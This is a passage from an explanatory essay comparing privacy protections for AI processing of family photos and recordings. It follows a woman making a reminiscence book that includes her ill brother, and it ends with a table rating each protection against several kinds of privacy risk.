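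*According to Me* (2026) shows how much work a thorough filter can take. To prepare personal photos and videos for a public dataset, the researchers had a model label each image "safe", "sensitive" or "private", and kept only the safe ones. Software blurred the faces. People then checked every image and video frame, blurring faces the software had missed and covering details such as names on conference badges and ticket numbers. This work makes sense for a dataset that strangers will download, but for Marta's album it would mean paying strangers to look at pictures she wants to keep private.

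#### The user's own rules

Marta could give the assistant a standing rule such as "Never record or mention my brother's health." The rule takes her only a sentence to write and reflects her family's circumstances better than a general filter can. But the all-or-nothing behaviour of the models tested in CIMemories, the 2025 benchmark, suggests that an assistant wouldn't follow it very precisely.

*Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrower kind of rule, which limits how precisely a chatbot may reveal a photo's location. A user might allow it to reveal the country but not the city, and a second model has to detect when the conversation reveals more than the user allowed. General models with written instructions could do this for countries and cities, but detecting finer details, such as the name of a restaurant,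 seemed to require a model trained for the task.

People also find it hard to write good rules in advance, because what they say about privacy often doesn't match what they decide about a particular photo. To follow Marta's rule, the assistant has to store a record that her brother's health is a sensitive subject, and that record suggests he is ill.

### Consent and other design choices

Radway and colleagues recommend asking separately for access to the data and for permission to infer sensitive facts from it. Marta's phone could show one prompt to let the app open her photos, then another to let it work out and record facts about people's health, religion or relationships. She could accept the first and refuse the second. This comes closer to the explicit consent that EU law requires, and the book would lose little. But the phone can enforce only her first answer, because it can't monitor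 what the company does on its servers.

They also propose that phones check new photos with a local model and warn the owner about sensitive ones. If Marta photographed a medical bill, the phone could suggest moving it to a hidden album. This would help with photos taken long after she granted access. They also want phones to log which photos an app opens, and model providers to ban the use of their models for invasive inferences. *Not Where You Think* similarly suggests a tool that warns people when a photo may reveal where it was taken but leaves the decision to them.

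These proposals are sensible, but nobody has shown that they change what people do over months of use. If Marta's phone warned her about every prescription and hospital bill, she might learn to dismiss the warnings.

None of this gives Tomas a say. The service could ask Marta whether he knows about the album, which would help a little, but it would be better to let her send him a link where he could answer for himself. Asking all 120 people in the album would be impractical, but the service could ask the few whose illnesses or troubles appear in it.

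#### Old photos of other people's lives

Reminiscence tools can avoid using family albums. Han and colleagues used about 2,000 archive photos of everyday life in China from the 1970s to the 1990s, sorted by date and by themes such as childhood, changing cities and life events like weddings. One of the experts they interviewed said that photos from a particular era can bring back memories even if the person has never seen them.

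Twelve people aged 60 or over tried the system and reported feeling more positive and less negative immediately afterwards. This small pilot measured only short-term mood, so it doesn't show that archive photos work as well as family ones. Archive photos also can't replace pictures of Tomas in a family book.

Users still talk about their relatives, so the recordings need protection too. The experts advised telling users in plain language what the system records, letting them pause or stop at any time, and storing the records locally or without names.

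### The protections compared

"Mostly" in the table means that a protection removes most of the risk if it works as designed. "Partly" means anything from a modest reduction in risk to one that works only on some models. The third column covers inferences by any model that processes the material, wherever it runs. The fourth shows whether people such as Tomas are better off.

| Protection | Provider sees the originals | Provider keeps the originals | Model infers sensitive facts | People who didn't agree | Disclosure to the wrong audience |
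|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Sealed cloud processing | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Selecting a few photos | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Removing metadata | No | No | Partly, for location | No | Partly, for location |
| Blurring faces or objects before upload | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
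| Small image changes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rewriting text on the device | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Refusals | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Filtering notes before storage | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The user's own rules | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Separate consent for inferences | No | No | Mostly, if refused | Partly | Partly |
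| Warnings about consequences | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Asking depicted persons | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly, for those asked | Partly |
| Archive photos | Mostly, for family photos | Mostly, for family photos | Partly | Partly | Partly |

No row has "Mostly" in every column, so Marta needs to combine several protections. The best combination for Tomas begins with Marta phoning him to ask which pictures she may use and whether the book may mention his illness. Suppose he is happy to appear with his cake but wants the illness left out.

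Marta then crops the shelf out of the birthday photo and removes the sentence about his illness from the recording before she uploads either. She also leaves out the picture with the hospital car park. She chooses a service that runs on her own computer or, if she needs a stronger model, in a sealed cloud. She refuses to let it infer anything about health, and she reads any message an assistant drafts before it goes out.

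The book loses a chapter that she may have wanted to write, and she can no longer ask the service when Tomas fell ill. He isn't completely protected, because a model could still detect that his jacket has become too big.

If Marta has time for only some of this, she should call Tomas and remove the clues. On-device processing would keep his diagnosis from the company, but their mother could still read about it in the printed book or find it by borrowing the tablet. As far as Marta knows, their mother is the person he most wants to keep it from.
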